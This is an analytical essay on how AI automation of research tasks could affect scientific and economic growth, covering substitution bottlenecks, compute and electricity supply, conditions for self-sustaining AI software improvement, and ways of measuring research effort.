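The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In the Cobb-Douglas case, σ is 1. When σ is below 1, a scarce input limits total output, however abundant the others are.

Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks. Economists usually combine them like this:

total research = [average of (output of each task)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

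When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so the tasks with the least output contribute most to the average. At σ = 0.5, the formula is the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is 2, so if nothing else changes, unlimited output on half the tasks only doubles the total.

In practice something else would change, because researchers would move to the tasks that AI can't do. Let AI do a share a of the tasks in unlimited amounts. Those tasks drop out of the average, since infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The L human researchers spread themselves over the remaining tasks, which gives each task L/(1−a) of their effort. The total is then

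[(1−a) × (L/(1−a))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without AI the total would be L, so unlimited AI can multiply research by at most (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)). Tadepalli derives this ceiling for AI research, using σ = 0.61 with a range of 0 to 0.83.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
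| 90% | 27 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

The value of σ matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is weak. Tadepalli took 0.61 from *GATE*, the model of AI automation, and economists who build such models draw on data about how machines replace labor across the economy. The figure was not measured in AI research, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold for chemistry or medicine. The closest thing to a measurement for science is an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of how the output of research teams in hundreds of fields depended on the strengths of their members. Their estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The study compared teams with different people rather than different machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

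For each target, the next table gives the smallest share of research tasks that AI would have to be able to do, even with unlimited computing power. It uses the required research factors for λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 and assumes that the number of human researchers grows by 1 percent a year.

| Target | Research effort, as a multiple of today's | Minimum share, σ = 0.3 | Minimum share, σ = 0.5 | Minimum share, σ = 0.61 |
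|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold today's rate for 20 years | 2.2 | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| Hold today's rate for 40 years | 5.0 | 57% | 45% | 37% |
| Restore the 1930s rate for 20 years | 9.2 | 76% | 64% | 55% |
| Double today's rate for 20 years | 12 | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| A century of progress in ten years | 1,180 | 99% | 97% | 93% |

Bottlenecks therefore matter much more for the dramatic forecasts than for steady progress. An AI that can do a third of research tasks could keep progress at today's rate for two decades, but achieving a century of progress in ten years requires AI to do nearly all research tasks.

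The number of AI systems is limited, and while it is small the bottleneck may not matter. In Tadepalli's model, AI effort simply adds to human effort as long as AI's share of the combined effort is no larger than the share of tasks it can do. If AI can do half the tasks, AI effort equal to human effort doubles research, as a simple headcount implies. Beyond that point, a headcount overstates the gain. With σ at 0.61 and AI still able to do half the tasks, AI effort ten times human effort raises research 4.3-fold instead of 11-fold, and a thousand times human effort raises it only 5.8-fold. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, ten times human effort still gives almost the full 11-fold increase, and a thousand times gives about a 210-fold increase.

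A fixed ceiling also means that growth eventually stops. Once AI is abundant, research effort grows only as fast as the number of people doing the remaining tasks, unless AI keeps taking over more of them:

growth of the ceiling = growth of human researchers + (yearly percentage fall in the human-only share) / (1−σ)

If the human workforce grows by 1 percent a year and σ is 0.61, AI has to take over 1.2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year to raise the ceiling by 4 percent a year. That share rises to 1.5 percent if σ is 0.5 and 2.1 percent if σ is 0.3.

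### Weak links in the whole economy

Machines have been taking over human tasks at about that pace for decades, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) by Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous model, and Christopher Tonetti. They asked an AI research tool to list essential tasks in several US industries and judge which ones machines performed in each period. For private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

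Productivity on automated tasks improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than on tasks people still did. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth, because machines would have kept improving but only on the same third of the tasks. These estimates depend heavily on the AI tool's judgments. If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower bound on the productivity growth gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

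Jones and Tonetti use this history to simulate the future. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. New ideas improve both, but machines much faster. Research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too, and the extra output pays for more research. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues.

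They set σ at 0.3, partly because a review of published estimates found that value for how well machines replace labor. They also note that the share of US income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen.

| | AI continues past trends | Every industry automates like the computer industry |
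|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.0% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The figures come from the version of March 29, 2026, and have continued to change. In Charles Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the growth rate in the fast case reaches 13 percent.

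Growth speeds up slowly because even unlimited improvement in some tasks adds little until the rest improve. If AI made all the software the economy uses infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If AI made all cognitive work, which earns about a third of GDP, infinitely productive, GDP would rise by a little under 20 percent.

That last calculation holds everyone else's tasks fixed. If the people and machines freed by AI moved to the remaining tasks, the ceiling formula would give a gain of nearly 80 percent. The smaller figure is a better guide to the first few years, and the larger one to the years after that.

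### Would AI change the model itself?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI and that it extrapolates from decades in which AI barely mattered. Coey was responding to an earlier version, in which AI raised output by only 4 percent by 2040. The fast case partly answers the objection, but Coey also argues that AI could change the idea production function itself. λ might rise if AI helps scientists choose experiments, and β might fall if it helps them find and combine earlier work.

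A formula in the March version makes it possible to test this. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback between ideas and output in one number, Φ. In the notation used here,

Φ = (λ/β) × (effect of ideas on people + s/(1−s) × effect of ideas on machines)

where s is the share of income that eventually goes to the owners of machines. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. When it is above 1, growth explodes. If AI continues past trends, the two effects are 0.5 and 4.13, s is 0.36 and Φ is about 0.95.

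Raising λ from 1 to 1.1 would lift Φ to 1.04, and lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would lift it to 1.02. Coey is therefore right that a small change in how research works could turn steady growth into explosive growth. The result is also fragile because the parameters that Jones and Tonetti list imply an s of 0.41, not the 0.36 they report, which alone would raise Φ to about 1.1.

But crossing the threshold does little to determine when growth would speed up. In the fast case Φ is 2.06, and the explosion still takes until about 2060. To get the same Φ from λ and β alone, AI would have to cut β/λ from 3 to about 1.4. A modest change in λ or β would greatly affect the distant future but have little effect over the next twenty years.

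Coey's other suggestions are harder to test. One is that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because removing them would be profitable. This is plausible, but inventors had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes some of the effect. Another is to add to the model a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment in AI. The model's machines can already replace people completely on any task the machines can do, so digital workers would change the result mainly if they could do tasks that other machines can't.

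The main disagreement is about the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, accepts the framework but predicts general-purpose robots as capable as people by about 2030. Human labor would then no longer be the weak link, and σ between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. Growth would exceed 30 percent by 2040, and energy would be among the new limits.

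Recent data on AI can support a much faster pace of automation than the historical one. At the pace implied by Tadepalli's estimate from time horizons, only about 8 percent of the research work that AI can't yet do would remain after a year, compared with more than 98 percent of human tasks in Jones and Tonetti's history.

But Tadepalli's estimate describes software and AI research, and much of the remaining work in other fields is physical. Bayesian Investor argues that robots now need mostly ordinary hardware engineering and more training data. If that is wrong, laboratories may continue at their historical pace long after AI has taken over most desk work.

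### More tasks or greater skill?

Benjamin Jones compares making AI models better at the research they already do with making them able to do more kinds of research. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to human labor or machines, whichever is cheaper. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity on those tasks, and σ.

Greater skill alone speeds up research surprisingly little. If machines account for a third of research spending, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. Making them infinitely productive makes progress 2.25 times as fast when σ is 0.5. Even that overstates AI's effect, because research machines include centrifuges and telescopes as well as computers. If AI can do only half of what machines do in research, infinite skill at that half speeds up progress by 44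 percent.

The speedup from automating more tasks is similarly limited if the machines don't improve. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and account for a third of spending. If they took over the other half at their present productivity, progress would again speed up 2.25-fold.

The large gains come from doing both. With the same starting point and σ = 0.5, the table shows the most that infinitely skilled machines could achieve after taking over part of the work people now do.

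| Share of human research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

For a tenfold speed-up, machines have to take over slightly more than half of human tasks. If they take over 60 percent, they also need to become about 100 times as productive, but if they take over 80 percent, 10 times is enough. Benjamin Jones concludes that a wider range of skills matters more than extreme skill, and that millions of AI geniuses would not transform a field in which people still had to do half the work.

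He assumes that twice the research effort produces twice the progress. If λ is 0.75 instead, the minimum share of human tasks needed for a tenfold speed-up rises from just over half to about two-thirds.

The estimates also cover only one field at a time. If AI accelerates software and mathematics but not medicine or construction, the slower fields limit economic growth just as slow tasks limit a research project. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. A tenfold speed-up in a few fields would therefore raise TFP growth by much less than tenfold.

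### Could dependence on equipment speed up growth?

Equipment has an advantage over people as a research input because a growing economy can keep buying more of it. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) argue that AI could speed up growth by making research depend more on equipment, mainly computers.

They collected data on 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, including the computing power each used, and estimated the developers' skill from their earlier publications. They used these data to estimate how much people and computers each contributed to progress on two standard vision tasks. A competitive firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as science and engineering research in the United States today. If all research became like this, they estimate, productivity would grow 1.7 to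 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

The gain comes from a feedback loop. Better technology raises output, part of the output buys more research equipment, and the equipment helps researchers improve technology further. In the notation used here, with k as the exponent on equipment and l as the exponent on researchers, the steady rate is

growth of A = (k + l) × population growth / (β − k)

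A larger k speeds up growth by raising the formula's numerator and lowering its denominator. Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate the formula with l = 0.4 and β = 0.5. With those values, raising equipment's share of research spending from 6 to 30 percent makes growth 1.9 times as fast, in line with their main estimate.

But a β of 0.5 is far below the estimates for the whole economy. With β at 2.4 and everything else the same, the loop makes growth only 1.4 times as fast, because more of the extra equipment goes toward offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

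The finding also comes from a field where the equipment is computers, which get cheaper every year. Research that needed more particle accelerators would also be capital-intensive, but its equipment costs wouldn't fall as fast. Dependence on equipment could also slow AI research in the short run. If testing an idea takes a large training run, a million AI researchers may have to wait for the same chips. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of his model. He notes that in some published estimates researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, while in others they can't do so at all.

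### Mathematics and drug trials

How much these limits matter depends on what testing an idea requires. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: choosing a question, thinking of a possible answer, designing something to test, and testing it. AI may help with all four, but they expect the fastest gains in design, where a model can search through more molecules or materials than a person could consider.

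Mathematics comes close to the case in which thinking is the only input, because checking a proof takes reasoning rather than experiments. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, produces proofs of this kind. An AI mathematician can therefore make an attempt, find the mistake and try again without waiting for anyone. It mostly needs computing power, though people may still choose which theorems are worth proving.

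A new drug has to pass through many more stages. For cancer, researchers may have to identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure of the protein involved and how cells modify it, and find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and finally people. AlphaFold speeds up one early step. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones (2026) calls AlphaFold a huge achievement but does not expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because so many of the remaining steps are experimental.

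Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivity of the four stages together, which probably understates how much a stage that doesn't improve would limit the gain. If AI made the first three stages ten times as productive and testing stayed the same, science would be a thousand times as productive by their formula. Taking the harmonic mean instead gives about a threefold gain. The threefold gain is much easier to believe for drugs, since a hospital that can test only a few more molecules has little use for a thousand times as many promising ones. Many scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test.

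The ceiling could differ widely between fields. Suppose, for illustration, that unlimited AI could do 95 percent of the work in a branch of mathematics but only 40 percent in drug development. With σ at 0.5, the formula would put the ceiling at 400-fold in mathematics and 2.8-fold in drug development.

Other sciences lie in between, and spending on equipment is a rough guide to where. Besiroglu and colleagues report that capital equipment and software made up about 6 percent of spending on science and engineering research at US universities in 2020. The share was 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics and materials science. These shares understate the dependence on experiments because they leave out buildings, materials and the wages of people who run the equipment. They also wouldn't reflect the wait to see what happens to patients, which is most of what makes a drug trial slow.

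Waiting for results delays discoveries but does not necessarily reduce the number made per year. If every trial takes five years but hospitals can run twice as many at once, twice as many drugs reach patients each year after a five-year delay. The number of patients, doctors and laboratories then limits the rate of progress. The length of the trials also limits it when researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next.

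Better thinking can also get more out of the same experiments. If one in ten candidate drugs passes its trials today, and AI could choose candidates so well that three in ten passed, the same hospitals and patients would yield three times as many drugs. That gain can't exceed tenfold, because at that point every candidate would pass. A thousandfold increase in AI researchers would not change that limit, but faster drug testing could, as could simulations accurate enough for regulators to accept in place of some trials.

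## Can the supply of AI researchers keep growing?

Every target, even holding progress at today's rate, requires research effort to rise year after year. AI can meet that need only if the number of AI researchers keeps rising too. That number could rise through more chips, a larger share of existing chips for research, or better software that lets each AI researcher use less computing power. Chips require money and electricity, so their growth must eventually slow. But AI can help improve software, so AI researchers might help increase their own number.

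### Chips, power and money

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

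These figures may understate how fast the capacity to run AI researchers is growing. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, if total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use grows about 1.75-fold.

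The table shows how far this growth would have to go to meet two targets. It starts with AI research effort at 0.5 percent of human effort, as estimated earlier from actual use, and assumes that only the number and quality of chips change. As before, λ is 0.75, β is 2.4 and the number of human researchers grows by 1 percent a year. The last column is based on the 21.5-fold increase in research effort needed for a tenfold speed-up at today's level of technology.

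| Growth in computing power | Time needed at 2.5-fold a year | Electricity use | AI effort, as a multiple of today's human workforce | Holds today's rate of progress for | Sustains a tenfold speed-up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 5 years | 170 GW | 0.5 | 12 years | – |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 years | 680 GW | 5 | 47 years | – |
| 10,000-fold | 10 years | 2,800 GW | 50 | 99 years | 2 years |
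| 100,000-fold | 12.6 years | 11,000 GW | 500 | 156 years | 8 years |

Seven or eight more years of growth at the present pace would supply enough AI researchers to hold progress steady until the 2070s. AI would fall slightly short for the first three years or so, but the human workforce, still growing by nearly 4 percent a year, would cover the gap. The tenfold speed-up could not begin until computing power had grown about 4,000-fold, and by then AI would need more than 300 times as much electricity as New York uses. If AI research effort started at 5 percent of human effort instead, a tenth as much growth would give the same results.

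Funding could limit the growth of AI computing before electricity does. If computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, then spending must grow about 1.85-fold a year for total computing power to grow 2.5-fold. As an illustration, if the world now spent 0.5 percent of its output on AI computing and output grew 3 percent a year, spending would reach 5 percent of output in about four years and 100 percent in about nine.

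Once spending reached its highest affordable share of output, computing power could still grow by about 33 percent a year as chips improved and the economy expanded. This rate is compounded continuously, like the 40 percent in the earlier formula. It is slightly too slow to sustain a tenfold speed-up, but about eight times the 4 percent that steady progress requires. If chips also stopped improving, computing power could grow only as fast as the economy. Economic growth of 3 percent a year would leave it just short of the 4 percent needed.

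Spending might stop growing much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that investors, rather than customers, fund most of AI developers' spending, so developers' budgets depend on what investors expect. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. And because chips wear out, the world has to keep buying them just to maintain the same number of AI researchers. If chip sales stopped growing today and each chip lasted five years, total computing power would level off at about three times what it is now.

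Developers can also move chips from other uses to research, and some are doing so quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The share can't keep growing that fast for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent. If it began at 0.1 percent, for example, it would now be 10 percent and could rise at most another tenfold.

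### Better software as population growth

If developers halve the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth, which supplies the extra researchers that steady progress needs in Jones's model. Better software supplies them even if the number of chips never changes.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of how AI might improve itself, shows how this changes the idea production function. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power used for AI research. If AI does all of that research, the number of effective researchers is C × A, and

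growth rate of A = α × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires r, the ratio λ/β, to be above 1. When it is, each doubling of all research done so far more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers available for the next round.

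For the whole US economy, r is about 0.3, so this kind of loop would die out if it depended on general technology. The earlier estimates of r for software range from below 1 to above 1.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The condition above assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli's model instead lets AI take over tasks gradually, and a self-sustaining acceleration then has two requirements:

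efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = yearly percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

Rapid improvement in efficiency cannot make up for AI taking over new tasks too slowly, or the reverse. If AI takes over tasks too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit research. If efficiency improves too slowly, a nearly fixed amount of AI labor must cover more and more work as AI takes over tasks.

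Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at leading developers. Software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli estimates the capability returns from the growth in METR's time horizons. He counts only the 46 percent of this growth that an earlier study attributes to better software, because his model holds the number of chips fixed. The human-only share then falls at a continuous rate of about 1.16 a year. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

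Both central estimates are above 1, but efficiency only barely. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges that cover the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent of the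 fastest fifth.

The rate of 0.92 pools four estimates. Three, based on the price of running models, the training of language models, and computer vision, lie between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth, only 0.09, comes from an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular improvements. Most of the efficiency gains since 2012 came from changes that help more as models get larger. On a fixed number of chips, only the small remainder of these gains would continue, and the efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

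If that is right, software progress depends on the growth in computing power that it is supposed to replace. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another possible explanation, which is that researchers looked for improvements that suit large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for different improvements, and nobody knows how many they would find.

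### Steady growth does not need an explosion

Values of r slightly below and slightly above 1 lead to opposite outcomes in the long run, but to similar ones for many years. The next table uses the simple equation in which AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year, or 92 percent compounded continuously, and λ is 0.75. The values for chess and language models come from earlier studies that Tadepalli lists for comparison.

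| r | Source of the estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Tadepalli, low end | Falls below 40% after 1.5 years and below 4% after 26 years |
| 0.83 | Chess programs | Falls below 40% after 9 years and below 4% after about 155 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli, central | Doubles after 11 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | Doubles after 1.5 years |
| 2.52 | Tadepalli, high end | Doubles after 1.2 years |

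At Tadepalli's central estimate, progress accelerates so slowly that a company might not notice for years. A sudden explosion in progress would require an r well above 1.

Steady progress across science requires much less from the loop. Even at the low end, the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run would rise 31-fold in 26 years. Combined with a 100-fold increase in computing power, this would raise AI research effort from 0.5 percent of today's human workforce to more than 15 times that workforce. That is enough to hold TFP growth at 1.25 percent a year for about 70 years, compared with 12 years from the extra chips alone. The extension would be much shorter if software progress stalls whenever computing power stops growing.

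### How strong is the loop today?

AI does not yet do all AI research, so the present loop is weaker than in the simple equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A one-point gain in a model's score from better software would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

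The observed productivity gain is at most about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly 9 percent per point compounded over 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about ten times as productive. Such self-reported gains are probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 percent per point.

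This estimate is consistent with Tadepalli's. His conditions describe where AI research is heading if AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent pace, while the 9 percent is an average over a period when AI did little of the work. The gain per point is probably rising. In one comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

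A loop too weak to sustain itself can still add a lot to efficiency. At 9 percent per point, every 10 percent of efficiency that people and new chips contribute leads to another 5.6 percent through better AI, then 3.2 percent, and so on, for a total of about 23 percent. Efficiency would grow 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, but it would still stop growing exponentially if the supply of people and chips did.

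The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. AI may be best at improving parts of the software that have little room left to improve. For example, if a program uses chips at 50 percent of their theoretical speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the harder parts.

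### How progress spreads between sectors

The loop described so far runs only through software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software allows more AI researchers to run, and they can design better chips. Those chips allow still more AI researchers to run, and they can improve software further. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector.

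A case with two sectors shows why such connections matter. Suppose AI does all research on both software and chips. The number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. On a steady path, each of the two technologies grows at its own r times the growth rate of researchers. Adding the two equations gives

r for software + r for chips = 1

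and growth accelerates when the sum is above 1. With an r of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither loop could sustain itself, but together they could.

The measured r for chips is about 5, far more than the example needs. But that figure describes transistor density on new chips, which factories have to make before anyone can run AI on them. AI also can't yet do most of the physical work of developing chips, so the link from software to chips is weaker than in the example.

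Growth explodes in this model if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, a date at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

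Those six years begin once AI has fully automated software research, which cannot happen in Tadepalli's model. The simulation is therefore a reason to think that an explosion could follow full automation, but it doesn't forecast when the explosion would happen.

The economic loop also changes the earlier calculation about money. If spending on AI computing stays at a fixed share of output, computing power grows at the combined rate of chip improvement and economic growth. When the economy grows by 3 percent a year, that rate is 33 percent, too little for a tenfold speed-up. But during such a speed-up TFP would grow by 12.5 percent a year, and output at least as fast, which would raise the rate to about 42 percent. Once under way, a tenfold speed-up could therefore generate enough output to pay for the chips it needs, if the world could build power plants and factories that quickly.

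Progress in AI may spread less easily to sciences in which answers are hard to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can quickly measure whether new code runs faster, so AI can practice that skill many times, but there is no similarly quick test for deciding which disease mechanism to study. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could therefore produce enormous numbers of AI researchers that are excellent at software and mathematics but only moderately useful in biology.

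### Delays and teamwork

Ord doubts that growth could become infinite even in theory. In the equations above, improvement is continuous, but a developer has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls this time the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so growth cannot become infinite however much each generation adds.

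Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and rises in each round by the square of its current level. Over five rounds it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. In the continuous version of this equation, efficiency reaches infinity by the end of the first round, when it has only doubled in the step-by-step version.

Growth can become infinite only if each generation takes less time than the one before and the times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord discusses computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's example, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would eventually grow 16-fold a year. That limit would rule out a literal singularity, but 16-fold growth would still be far more than a tenfold speed-up of science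 requires.

A limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel could matter at lower growth rates. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. A fixed λ implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which he finds implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they can plan the next.

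In Trammell's model, either the number of researchers or the means of coordinating them, such as software that manages teams of AI agents, limits research, whichever is scarcer. If coordination improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but not keep it rising indefinitely.

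Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of coordination, so past data can't show which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. This could show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit.

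Holding progress steady is less likely to run into this limit, because it requires only five times today's research effort after 40 years. The United States has already expanded its research effort 23-fold with human researchers, who take far longer to train and brief than copies of an AI model.

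## How should research effort be measured when AI does part of the work?

Dividing research spending by a wage measures research effort well as long as most of the money pays for people. If AI does a large share of the work at a small share of the cost, this calculation can miss most of the change in effort. There are several alternatives, but each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
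|---|---|---|
| Human headcount | People who do research | All work done by AI |
| R&D spending divided by wages | Everything laboratories pay for, including AI | AI that laboratories get free, and falls in the price of AI |
| AI spending divided by wages | Workers the AI budget could have hired | Whether the AI did as much as those workers would have |
| Hours saved | Human time that AI frees | Work nobody would have attempted without AI |
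| Share of tasks completed | How often AI succeeds at what people give it | Work that people never give it |
| People needed for the same result | Labor the output would have required | Whether the output was worth that much labor |

### One researcher, five answers

AI developers have published the most detailed figures, which show how much the measures can differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. To convert this into a number of researchers, we can assume, for illustration, that a skilled worker costs $120,000 a year, or $480 for each of 250 working days, and that an OpenAI researcher costs ten times as much.

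| Measure | The researcher counts as | The AI counts as | Increase in effort from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human headcount | 1 | 0 | none |
| R&D spending divided by wages | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Headcount, plus AI spending divided by wages | 1 | 5 | 500% |
| Headcount, plus hours that AI agents ran | 1 | 3.1 | 310% |
| Share of tasks completed | 1 | 0.85 | 85% |

The second and third rows use the same dollars and the same wage. They differ tenfold because the researcher counts as one person in the third, although the company pays that person as much as ten ordinary skilled workers. For a whole country, where the average researcher earns close to the skilled wage, the two measures would be nearly equal. The 50 percent in the second row is too high because it leaves out the computers that researchers use for experiments. If those cost another $4,800 a day, AI would add only 25 percent.

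Another problem is that list prices can overstate AI's contribution. OpenAI doesn't pay them, and if running the models costs it half as much, the AI counts as 2.5 workers instead of 5. Researchers who never see a bill may also use AI for jobs worth less than the list price.

An estimate of OpenAI's total AI use should start from the average rather than the median, because a few people use far more than everyone else. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Even if the bottom half had used nothing, the average would have been at least $940 (a tenth of $7,000 plus four-tenths of $600). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were running up bills of $23,000 a day.

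The fourth row uses OpenAI's data from August, when AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Running time is easy to record, but it counts six hours spent on a failed approach the same as six hours spent fixing a serious bug. The measure of human work is also imprecise, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

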